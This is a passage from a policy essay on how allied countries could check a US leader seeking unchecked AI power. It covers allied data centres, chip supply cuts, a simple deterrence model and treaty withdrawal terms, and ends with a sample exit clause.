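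The allied half would also take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They estimate that each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American centre roughly $550 million over its life, so companies would have good reason to resist building in the slower countries. Once the allied centres exist, slow construction helps the allies, because a president who lost them would need about two years to replace them at home.

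On current trends, the allies will hold far less than half of the world's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 percent by the end of the decade, and that Europe will hold less than that. Europe and these other countries would together have under 22 percent, and much of the planned building is in the Gulf states, India and Brazil, which are not founders.

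A host government can inspect a data centre, cut its power or send in the police, and no American official could lawfully stop it. Armed force can still reach a distant site, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. But an American president who bombed a data centre in an allied country would only destroy computing power that he wanted to use.

Putting a data centre abroad does not by itself prevent American control of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers reach many systems remotely through cloud services. By Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American president could press one of them to run a job in a British data centre as easily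 as in Texas, and the job would run until the British government noticed and stopped it. Without a licensing system, compute abroad therefore has the same weakness as a kill switch, though nobody can cut the allies off from a building in their own country.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host compute to the oil exporters of OPEC. They think even a single-digit share of the world's compute would probably be enough to do real harm if the hosts could credibly take it offline. This is plausible for commercial harm, since American companies would lose revenue and customers would lose services. A leader planning a coup would care much less about those losses, because the data centres in his own country might be all he needed.

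### What the allies supply

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and its largest manufacturer, TSMC, earns 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips that other companies design. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The third big memory maker, Micron, is American but has long done most of its manufacturing in Asia.

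American factories could replace only part of this by late 2026. TSMC began making chips for Nvidia's Blackwell generation in Arizona in 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, using Dutch machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States depends on its partners for capabilities that no amount of domestic investment could quickly replicate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that chip production already limits how fast anyone can build AI computing centres and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. American companies are therefore unlikely to have large reserves of new chips.

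Cutoffs of the three kinds of supply would take effect at very different speeds. If Taiwan stopped shipping finished chips, the shortage would begin with the next delivery. If South Korea stopped shipping memory, it would begin once chip makers had used up their stocks. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, factories in Arizona could keep making chips with the machines they had until those needed parts or servicing. The main damage would be to factories still under construction.

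The Netherlands could do serious damage by withholding chip supplies on its own, because every stage of production is necessary and a few countries dominate some of them. An ordinary embargo can fail if one seller cheats. A refusal by Taiwan would take effect fastest, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, so Taiwan would have no key and no founder's vote. Taiwan is also the supplier least likely to join an embargo, because it relies on the United States for protection against China.

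### How slowly a supply cut works

If leading AI systems elsewhere grow by a factor *g* each year, a stock of chips that stops growing will equal 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of the frontier after *t* years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would fall to 63 percent of the frontier after six months and 40 percent after twelve.

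Later estimates range from about the same rate to nearly double that. The total computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Frozen stock after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
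|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, to 2025 | 2.5× | 93% | 63% | 40% |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 2.6× | 92% | 62% | 38% |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 91% | 55% | 30% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 88% | 47% | 22% |

The last row is probably too high as a forecast. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the Epoch study, the capacity figure comes from a model of how many long tasks a chip can serve at once. When Epoch checked the model against a real system, one Nvidia chip reached about half its calculated output. Epoch also expects slower growth. The move from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but the next generation should raise it only about 2.2-fold. New computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold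 in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

Whichever row is right, a president would still have around nine-tenths of the frontier's computing power a month after the allies stopped deliveries, so a supply cut is too slow to stop a seizure of power that takes weeks.

Even the twelve-month figures are too favourable to the allies, because most of the frontier is in the United States. If the rest of the world outside China holds 18 percent of compute and grows 2.5-fold a year, it would need about eighteen months to match the American 72 percent, even if American compute stopped growing. Suppliers could shorten this by sending the allies the chips that America no longer received. If the allies got 90 percent of new production and world output kept growing at the same rate, they would overtake the United States in about six months. But chips need buildings and electricity, and construction takes about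 three years in Britain, Germany and South Korea, so many of the chips would sit in warehouses.

A frozen stock of chips also becomes more useful as software improves. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months. If that continued for a year, the same chips could do the work of 2.8 times as many. Foreign rivals would benefit from better software too, so the United States would still fall behind them. But a leader trying to overpower his own legislature would still benefit from the improvement, because he does not need to stay ahead of countries such as Japan.

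He could also reassign chips from other work. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Doubling the share that does would make up for about nine months of an embargo, though the businesses that had been using those chips would object. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the working life of such equipment as three to six years, so an embargo would not soon leave him without working chips.

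The threat to cut off chip supplies is much stronger against a leader who plans to rule for years. He would have to explain why American industry was falling behind, and foreign armies and companies would gain more each quarter from the chips he could not buy.

### When leaving pays

A simple inequality shows how these levers affect the leader's choice. He leaves if

*pB* − *C* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the compute still runs after the exit, *B* is the gain from using it unchecked, *C* is the cost of retaliation and *S* is the value of staying. Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is 30 and *S* is 20. Leaving is then worth 100*p* − 30, and this exceeds 20 when *p* is above 0.5. The numbers are invented and matter only in relation to one another.

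While technical locks reduce *p*, data centres abroad reduce *B*, because an exit leaves the leader with less compute. In the example where the project owns a fifth of the world's compute, he would lose about 13 percent of the compute he could use before. If the gain shrinks in proportion, *B* falls to 87 and leaving is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.57. If half of all the compute he could use were in allied countries, *B* would fall to 50 and leaving would never be worthwhile. The gain may not shrink in proportion, however. Losing half the machines changes nothing if a tenth of them is enough for his plan, but it might defeat the plan if he needs more than the machines at home can provide.

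A supply cut mainly raises *C*. Benefits that only members receive raise *S*. MacAskill suggests several, including first claim on the newest chips, shared costs and access to foreign talent. A lost chip delivery should count only once, either as a benefit of staying or as a punishment for leaving.

| Situation | *B* | *C* | *S* | Leaving pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 |
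| Allies switch off 13% of the compute | 87 | 30 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Allies switch off half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.00 (never pays) |
| Harsher retaliation | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Leader feels a tenth of the retaliation | 100 | 3 | 20 | 0.23 |
| The same, and he gains nothing by staying | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |

The last two rows show the main weakness of retaliation as a deterrent, which is that the country suffers the shortages and lost trade while the leader gains from unchecked power. If he feels only a tenth of the harm, the allies would have to hurt the United States ten times as much to have the same effect on him. A president who expects to lose the next election, or to face prosecution afterwards, may also see little value in staying in the treaty. He would then leave even if his chance of success were very small.

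Timing makes this worse, because a leader who expects to win within weeks may assume that he will never suffer most of *C*. He may expect the allies to make a deal with whoever controls the world's largest concentration of AI. The allies' hesitation lowers *C* further. If he thinks there is a one in three chance that they will retaliate, they must threaten harm of 90 to create an expected harm of 30.

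Costs to the country can still influence a leader's decision through the people he relies on. Chip companies, generals and members of Congress would suffer from an embargo without sharing in the leader's gain, so they might refuse to help him. This constrains him only while he needs their help. Measures that reduce *p* do not depend on anyone caring about the country, so they should deter a reckless leader better than measures that raise *C*.

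### American counter-pressure and allied resolve

The United States can also cut off its allies' chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips in their data centres, and even the Dutch lithography machines used to make those chips depend on light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping exports of AI compute to most countries. The Trump administration later rescinded it, but CNAS thinks the rule had already shown other governments that Washington was willing and able to control access. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also applied US export controls to model weights trained on hardware under US control, unless the developer published them. A president who revived that provision could claim legal authority over a model trained in Japan on American chips.

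Allies would also lose access to American AI services. Abecassis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could restrict these services, hold back their best systems or demand worse terms of trade from countries that depend on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that even a copy of a model running in a local data centre needs regular updates from its developer to stay competitive. The allies have already felt some of this pressure through the export controls on two Anthropic models.

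An embargo would also be expensive for the suppliers. The United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so TSMC and the Korean memory makers would be giving up by far their largest AI market. A broad halt to Taiwanese chip exports would damage much more than AI. Insurance Journal estimates that industries using chips directly as inputs produce almost $6 trillion of goods worldwide. To avoid this damage, allies would have to limit the embargo to AI chips and their parts, and American companies might then buy some through third countries, as Chinese companies have done.

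MacAskill suggests that suppliers could threaten to sell to China instead. This threat would worry the United States less than it once would have, because it now allows some of these sales itself. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. Britain and Japan would not welcome a stronger China either, so they might not carry out the threat.

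Past behaviour gives little reason to expect the allies to act boldly. They avoided serious confrontation when the United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China, but it did so at Washington's urging. MacAskill calls many of the threats in his plan "far outside the current realm of likelihood". He argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and that another country might use it to leave them powerless. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would require little of the United States.

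MacAskill offers that second argument to explain why the United States would join, and it is much weaker as a reason to stay. A president would give up little by joining, but one who wants unchecked control of AGI stands to gain enormously by leaving. His first argument is better, since fear of losing all influence could well make allies bolder. But they might not become bold enough to act until the United States had installed the chips it needed, when stopping new deliveries would achieve least. The data centres in their own countries would be more useful then, because a government could cut the power the same day.

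## Exit terms that slow a leader down

Allies can cut power or withhold chips only after a president has decided to leave, and they may not dare to. The treaty's drafters can act earlier, because they choose how long a lawful exit takes, who must approve it and what must stop in the meantime. A president can ignore the treaty's wording, but that wording still determines whether an exit is lawful.

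### Leaving out the exit clause

MacAskill's draft treaty has no exit clause, and the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* do not mention withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a president's right to leave would therefore depend on the founders' intentions and the nature of the treaty.

That test is vague because it was a compromise, as the law professor Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock proposed two lists to the UN commission that drafted the Convention. Under his proposal, states could leave commercial treaties, alliances, agreements on technical cooperation and the founding treaties of international organisations, but not treaties on boundaries, peace or disarmament. The commission disagreed over the lists and settled for the present wording.

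MacAskill's treaty would fit on both lists. It founds an international organisation that sells shares and develops a technology, which helps a president who wants to leave. It also forbids members to train models using more than 10^27 operations without the organisation's approval, which resembles disarmament and helps the allies.

The treaty in Forethought's text is interim, and its members are to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A president could argue that members may leave a temporary treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee drew a similar distinction in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It held that no state could leave the covenant, partly because the covenant was not temporary. The committee also reasoned that the drafters had left out an exit clause on purpose, since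 they had put one in related treaties. The allies could make that second argument too, because the permanent agreement of Intelsat, MacAskill's model, let members withdraw voluntarily.

The United States has withdrawn before from a treaty with no exit clause. In 2005 it left the protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over consular rights, the kind of dispute that had led to *Medellín*. It apparently meant to leave at once, without the year's notice that Article 56 requires.

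States that leave treaties sometimes come back. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes how Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They all returned within a few years and accepted the polite fiction that they had only stopped taking part. A return after a few years would be too late to matter for a compute veto.

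Drafters can also explicitly forbid withdrawal, though they rarely do. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which keeps the lease in force until both countries agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has objected to the base for decades, but the United States is still there. The ban has held because the country that benefits from it occupies the base. Allies would have similar control over AI compute only if the data centres were on their soil or they held the keys themselves.

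### Notice periods and the North Korean case

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it states the extraordinary events that justify leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys eight arms control and environmental regimes, incorrectly gives the notice period as six months. North Korea is the only member that has used the clause.

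On 12 March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice after talks with the United States. Almost ten years later, on 10 January 2003, it ended the suspension and claimed that it had only one more day to wait. A new notice would have delayed its withdrawal until April. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, according to Finke, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

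A compute treaty with the same gap would let a president give twelve months' notice, then suspend it on the last day in return for a concession. That president or a successor could then leave overnight years later. The drafters can prevent this by stating that a suspended or revoked notice lapses and that any new notice starts the full period again. The rule places little burden on an honest government, which can still change its mind during the notice period.

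Drafters also have to choose the length of the notice period. The most common periods are six and twelve months, according to Helfer. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could still stay ahead. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of those in an earlier study of 86 agreements.

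This reasoning applies better to a treaty between rivals than to an allied veto. If an outside country were catching up, the allies could approve a larger training run within days, without anyone needing to leave. Finke distinguishes relaxing an agreement's limits from ending it. The founders of a joint project could relax the limits together without freeing one leader from all of them.

A longer notice period can give voters a say in the decision. The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Joe Biden, who soon reversed it.

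That timing was a coincidence, but a treaty could require it by delaying any exit until the country has held a national election. If a leader cancelled the election, his country would remain a member indefinitely. Similarly, a state that denounces the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound by them until peace returns.

### Obligations that outlast membership

A survival clause keeps some duties in force after a member leaves. The best-known example is in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets foreign investors in energy projects take governments to arbitration. A member can leave on one year's notice, but existing investments keep their protection for another twenty years.

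Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. In 2017 Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim against Italy for refusing it an offshore permit, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded the company €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left the treaty. France, Germany and Poland withdrew in December 2023, partly because the treaty protected fossil fuel projects. Its sunset clause protects existing investments in those three countries until December 2043.

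The European governments tried to shorten this period. In June 2024 the European Union and nearly all its members declared that the treaty's arbitration rules and survival clause had never applied to disputes between an EU investor and an EU country. Their legal case was stronger than a single government's would have been, because the investor's home country and the country being sued agreed. But the declaration could not remove the rights of investors from Japan or Switzerland, and tribunals have mostly rejected the argument even for EU investors.

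The clause has been hard to escape because private companies can enforce it and have a financial reason to. A compute veto would mainly benefit allied governments, which a president could pressure into waiving it. The drafters should therefore require every remaining founder to agree to a waiver. They could also let companies that own shares in the project bring claims, although a tribunal's award of money would not stop the computers from running.

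Twenty years would be far too long for duties that continue after withdrawal, because AI hardware wears out in three to six. Five years would cover most of the chips a country acquired as a member. These duties should also be narrow and tied to specific items, such as a ban on using jointly trained models for listed purposes without consent.

The United States already imposes similar conditions on other countries. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, countries that receive American nuclear material under a cooperation agreement must keep safeguards on it for as long as they hold it, even if the agreement ends. If a partner without nuclear weapons tests one, or abandons international safeguards, the United States may demand the material and equipment back. Allies could attach the same kind of condition to lithography machines and memory chips. They would have trouble recovering the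 hardware if a president refused to return it, but American negotiators could hardly object that the condition is unprecedented.

### Requiring a vote in parliament

Section 1250A is an attempt to use American law alone to give Congress a say over leaving NATO. Courts in three other countries have considered whether a government needs its legislature's approval to leave a treaty, and the timing of their rulings mattered as much as the reasoning.

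| Country and treaty | Notice given | Ruling | Exit date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, European Union | 29 March 2017 | 24 January 2017 | 31 January 2020 | Parliament approved the notice and the country left |
| South Africa, International Criminal Court | 19 October 2016 | 22 February 2017 | Would have been 19 October 2017 | The government revoked the notice and the country stayed |
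| Philippines, International Criminal Court | 17 March 2018 | 16 March 2021 | 17 March 2019 | The country had already left |

In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that ministers could not give notice of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament. Membership had given people rights in British law that ministers could not remove alone. The court ruled before ministers had given notice, so there was no notice to undo. Parliament passed a short act within two months, and the government kept to its planned date for giving notice. Parliament's involvement did not change the outcome, because voters had chosen to leave in a referendum and most members of Parliament did not want to defy them.

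The South African case is more encouraging for supporters of a veto. The government gave notice of withdrawal from the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, without asking Parliament. The High Court in Pretoria ruled 126 days later that this was unconstitutional and ordered the government to revoke the notice, which it did on 7 March 2017. The Rome Statute requires a year's notice, so almost eight months remained when the High Court ruled. If the statute had required only three months, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, South Africa would have left before the ruling.

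President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began to examine killings in his war on drugs. Senators and others sued two months after he gave notice, and the Philippine Supreme Court heard arguments that year. It dismissed the case as moot one day short of two years after the exit took effect. The justices added that a president's power to leave treaties has limits, for instance when the Senate approved a treaty on the condition that it have a say in leaving.

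Philippine police arrested Duterte on the International Criminal Court's warrant in March 2025, even though the Philippines had left the Rome Statute. Under the statute, a former member is still bound by the obligations that arose while it belonged. Police could arrest him because he had left office and quarrelled with his successor. A duty to hand over a former leader that survives withdrawal may deter a leader who expects to lose power someday, but it should worry him much less if he expects AI to keep him in office.

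A compute treaty could require the legislature's approval for a notice of withdrawal to be valid. The European Union's exit clause partly does this by letting a member decide to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements", but the British courts had to work out what those requirements were. A better clause would give a notice no effect unless it includes an act of the legislature that names the treaty and approves withdrawal from it.

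Helfer explains that a state that tries to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions remains a member. The allies could therefore treat a president's withdrawal letter as void if it lacked the required vote, without waiting for an American court. Putting the vote requirement in the treaty might also make it easier to defend in the United States than Section 1250A. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in 2020 that giving notice under an exit clause is part of executing a treaty. If the clause itself requires a vote, a president who skips the vote is hardly executing the treaty. This argument is untested, and lawyers who share Yoo's view would probably answer that a treaty cannot take away a power that the Constitution gives the president.

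### What stops on the day of the notice

A president who gave notice of withdrawal would normally keep his country's rights under the agreement, including the right to ask for new training runs, until the exit took effect. An exit term that automatically changes what members may do as soon as one of them gives notice removes that advantage.

The strongest exit terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Article XV of its draft treaty requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing country must remove any cluster of AI chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s from its territory or permanently disable it, under foreign supervision. The country must also give up advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it still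 faces "protective actions", which range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

In the draft's commentary, MIRI acknowledges that these duties go beyond the withdrawal provisions it could readily find in past treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. The larger problem is that the departing country has to do the dismantling. An American president who wanted to leave in order to use the chips would not destroy them first, and Britain or Japan would be extremely unlikely to bomb the United States to make him. MIRI designed the treaty for a coalition that includes China, whose members might find threats of force more believable than allies would. The commentary also mentions alternatives that need less cooperation, including chips that stop working when other countries no longer renew their licences.

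For an allied veto, a freeze on new permissions would be more practical. From the day a country gave notice of withdrawal, the key-holders could not approve any new large training run or deployment for it, or decrypt any model weights for it. Its hospitals and businesses could continue their ordinary computing. Like the snapback procedure for Iran, the freeze would follow from one act, and nobody would need to win a vote to impose it.

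A freeze on all computing would put more pressure on the president, but the threat would be less believable because the freeze would harm ordinary users. The narrower freeze, though, requires locks that can distinguish ordinary jobs from forbidden ones, or at least separate keys for the largest clusters.

An exit fee is another possibility. Huysmans and Crombez give penalty payments and notice periods as examples of exit conditions. In MacAskill's project, a founder that left could forfeit part of its stake, which is 52 percent for the United States. A leader who expected to control the most powerful AI in the world would gladly pay. The fee would mainly deter exits for ordinary commercial reasons, which the allies have the least cause to prevent.

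### The case for an open door

Every restriction on leaving a treaty gives a country another reason not to join. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government does not know whether an agreement will turn out well, and it will promise more if it can get out of a bad one. *Exit, No Exit* (2010), a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau that Helfer cites, found exit clauses in 60 percent of 142 treaties chosen at random. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none, however, so governments sometimes accept a treaty without an exit clause when much is at stake.

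*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that an exit clause with a long notice period insures a member in two ways. The member can leave if circumstances change, and the wait protects it against sudden opportunism by other members. An American negotiator might accept a slow exit for the United States because it would also bind the Netherlands, whose lithography machines are hard to replace.

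Easy exit also seems less dangerous than it sounds, because states seldom use it. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, and members had left only 191 of them, or 3.5 percent. But most of these agreements were routine, so the figures are little evidence of how often leaders would leave a treaty that keeps them from gaining unchecked power.

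Helfer's most useful point for a compute treaty is that withdrawal is public, while cheating can be secret. A government that cannot withdraw may break the agreement and hide it. Allies would much rather receive notice of an exit than discover months later that a forbidden model was running. The same reasoning counts against a harsh freeze, since a president who knows he will lose his permissions if he gives notice has a reason not to give it. The drafters can reduce this problem by also triggering the freeze on other warning signs, such as a missing usage report.

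A treaty that nobody can leave also raises a democratic objection, because it lets one generation decide for the next. Voters who elect a new government expect it to be able to change policy. Thomas Jefferson made an extreme version of this argument in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after nineteen years, one year less than the twenty-year clause in the Energy Charter Treaty.

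Democracies do bind their successors, through constitutions, public debt and long leases, so the objection to binding later voters cannot rule out every lasting commitment. It also applies with more force to a coup, which would take the choice away from all later voters. But supporters of a veto cannot rely on the point about coups alone, because most presidents who want to leave will not be planning one and may just think the agreement is bad.

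MacAskill lists avoiding the lock-in of major decisions among the aims of his project. In a footnote, Forethought records that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of AI safety. A country that had signed his treaty could reach the same conclusions and want to leave for good reasons.

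A treaty could bar exits for a fixed term, as the North Atlantic Treaty did for its first twenty years. Finke proposes that an AI treaty end after five years unless its members extend it. An allied veto needs to last only through the period when one leader could use AI to overpower everyone else, so a term of five or ten years with no exit might be enough. But nobody knows when that period will begin or end, and a leader could wait for a known expiry date and prepare for it. Finke sees the same problem with AI developers, who could spend the last months of the term preparing to expand.

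Blackmail by key-holders is also a greater danger when a country cannot leave. A permanent right can outlast the relations that produced it. Cuba agreed to the Guantánamo lease under governments friendly to the United States, and its present government cannot end it. Allies stay reasonable when they know the United States can leave if they ask for too much.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines several of these terms. "Controlled use" means a use that needs the allies' consent, such as a very large training run or the deployment of a new model.

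1. A member may withdraw by written notice that includes an act of its national legislature approving withdrawal from this agreement by name. A notice without such an act has no effect as a withdrawal.
2. Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after the notice, or thirty days after the first meeting of a national legislature elected since the notice, whichever is later. The other founders may unanimously agree to an earlier date.
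3. A notice lapses if the member revokes or suspends it. Any later notice starts the full period again.
4. If a member gives notice, declares that this agreement no longer binds it or fails to deliver a usage report on time, the key-holders shall approve no new controlled use for it and shall not decrypt model weights for it, unless all the other founders agree. The freeze ends if the member revokes the notice or declaration, or delivers the report. Licences for ordinary work continue.
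5. For five years after withdrawal, controlled uses of chips and models that the member obtained under this agreement still need consent. The key-holders shall keep licensing ordinary work on those chips.
6. If an arbitration panel finds that key-holders refused consent for reasons this agreement does not allow, the member may withdraw six months after a notice that meets paragraph 1, without waiting for an election, and paragraph 5 does not apply.

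Suppose a US president wants to use a new model against his opponents within weeks. He sends the allies a letter of withdrawal on 1 February 2029. The letter triggers the freeze, but it does not end US membership without an act of Congress. Even if a loyal Congress passes the act that same day, the withdrawal still has to wait for the Congress elected in November 2030, which meets on 3 January 2031. The earliest exit date is 2 February 2031, two years after the letter. If he cancels the election, the withdrawal cannot take effect.

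A leader would probably not use the withdrawal clause. He might claim that the model was doing ordinary work, or run it secretly and file false reports. If the chips need allied signatures and he has no decrypted copy of the weights, he can run little during the freeze. If he already has a decrypted copy and enough unlocked chips, the clause gives the allies only a sound legal position.

Suppose voters have concluded, as MacAskill partly has, that the dangers were smaller than they seemed. They elect a president and a Congress who promise to leave, and the new government gives notice on the same day, with the act attached. Ordinary computing continues throughout. The allies can approve new controlled uses if they all agree, and they can let the country leave early, but a single ally's refusal could make it wait the full two years. After leaving, it would still need consent for controlled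 uses of its old chips until 2036, but it could freely use chips and models acquired outside the agreement.

For the United States, the wait would range from twelve months to about twenty-seven, depending on when it gave notice in the congressional election cycle. British parliaments can last five years, so Britain could wait much longer under the same wording. The founders might let a referendum replace the election.

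A two-year wait to leave the treaty is far too long for a leader who must act before his opponents organise, though a country that has merely changed its mind can tolerate it. The clause works badly for an honest country that needs to act quickly, for instance one that fears China is about to overtake it while an ally withholds consent. It could not leave in time, so it would have to persuade the other founders to approve a larger training run. They should be easier to persuade because they would face the same rival, unless they feared their partner more than China.
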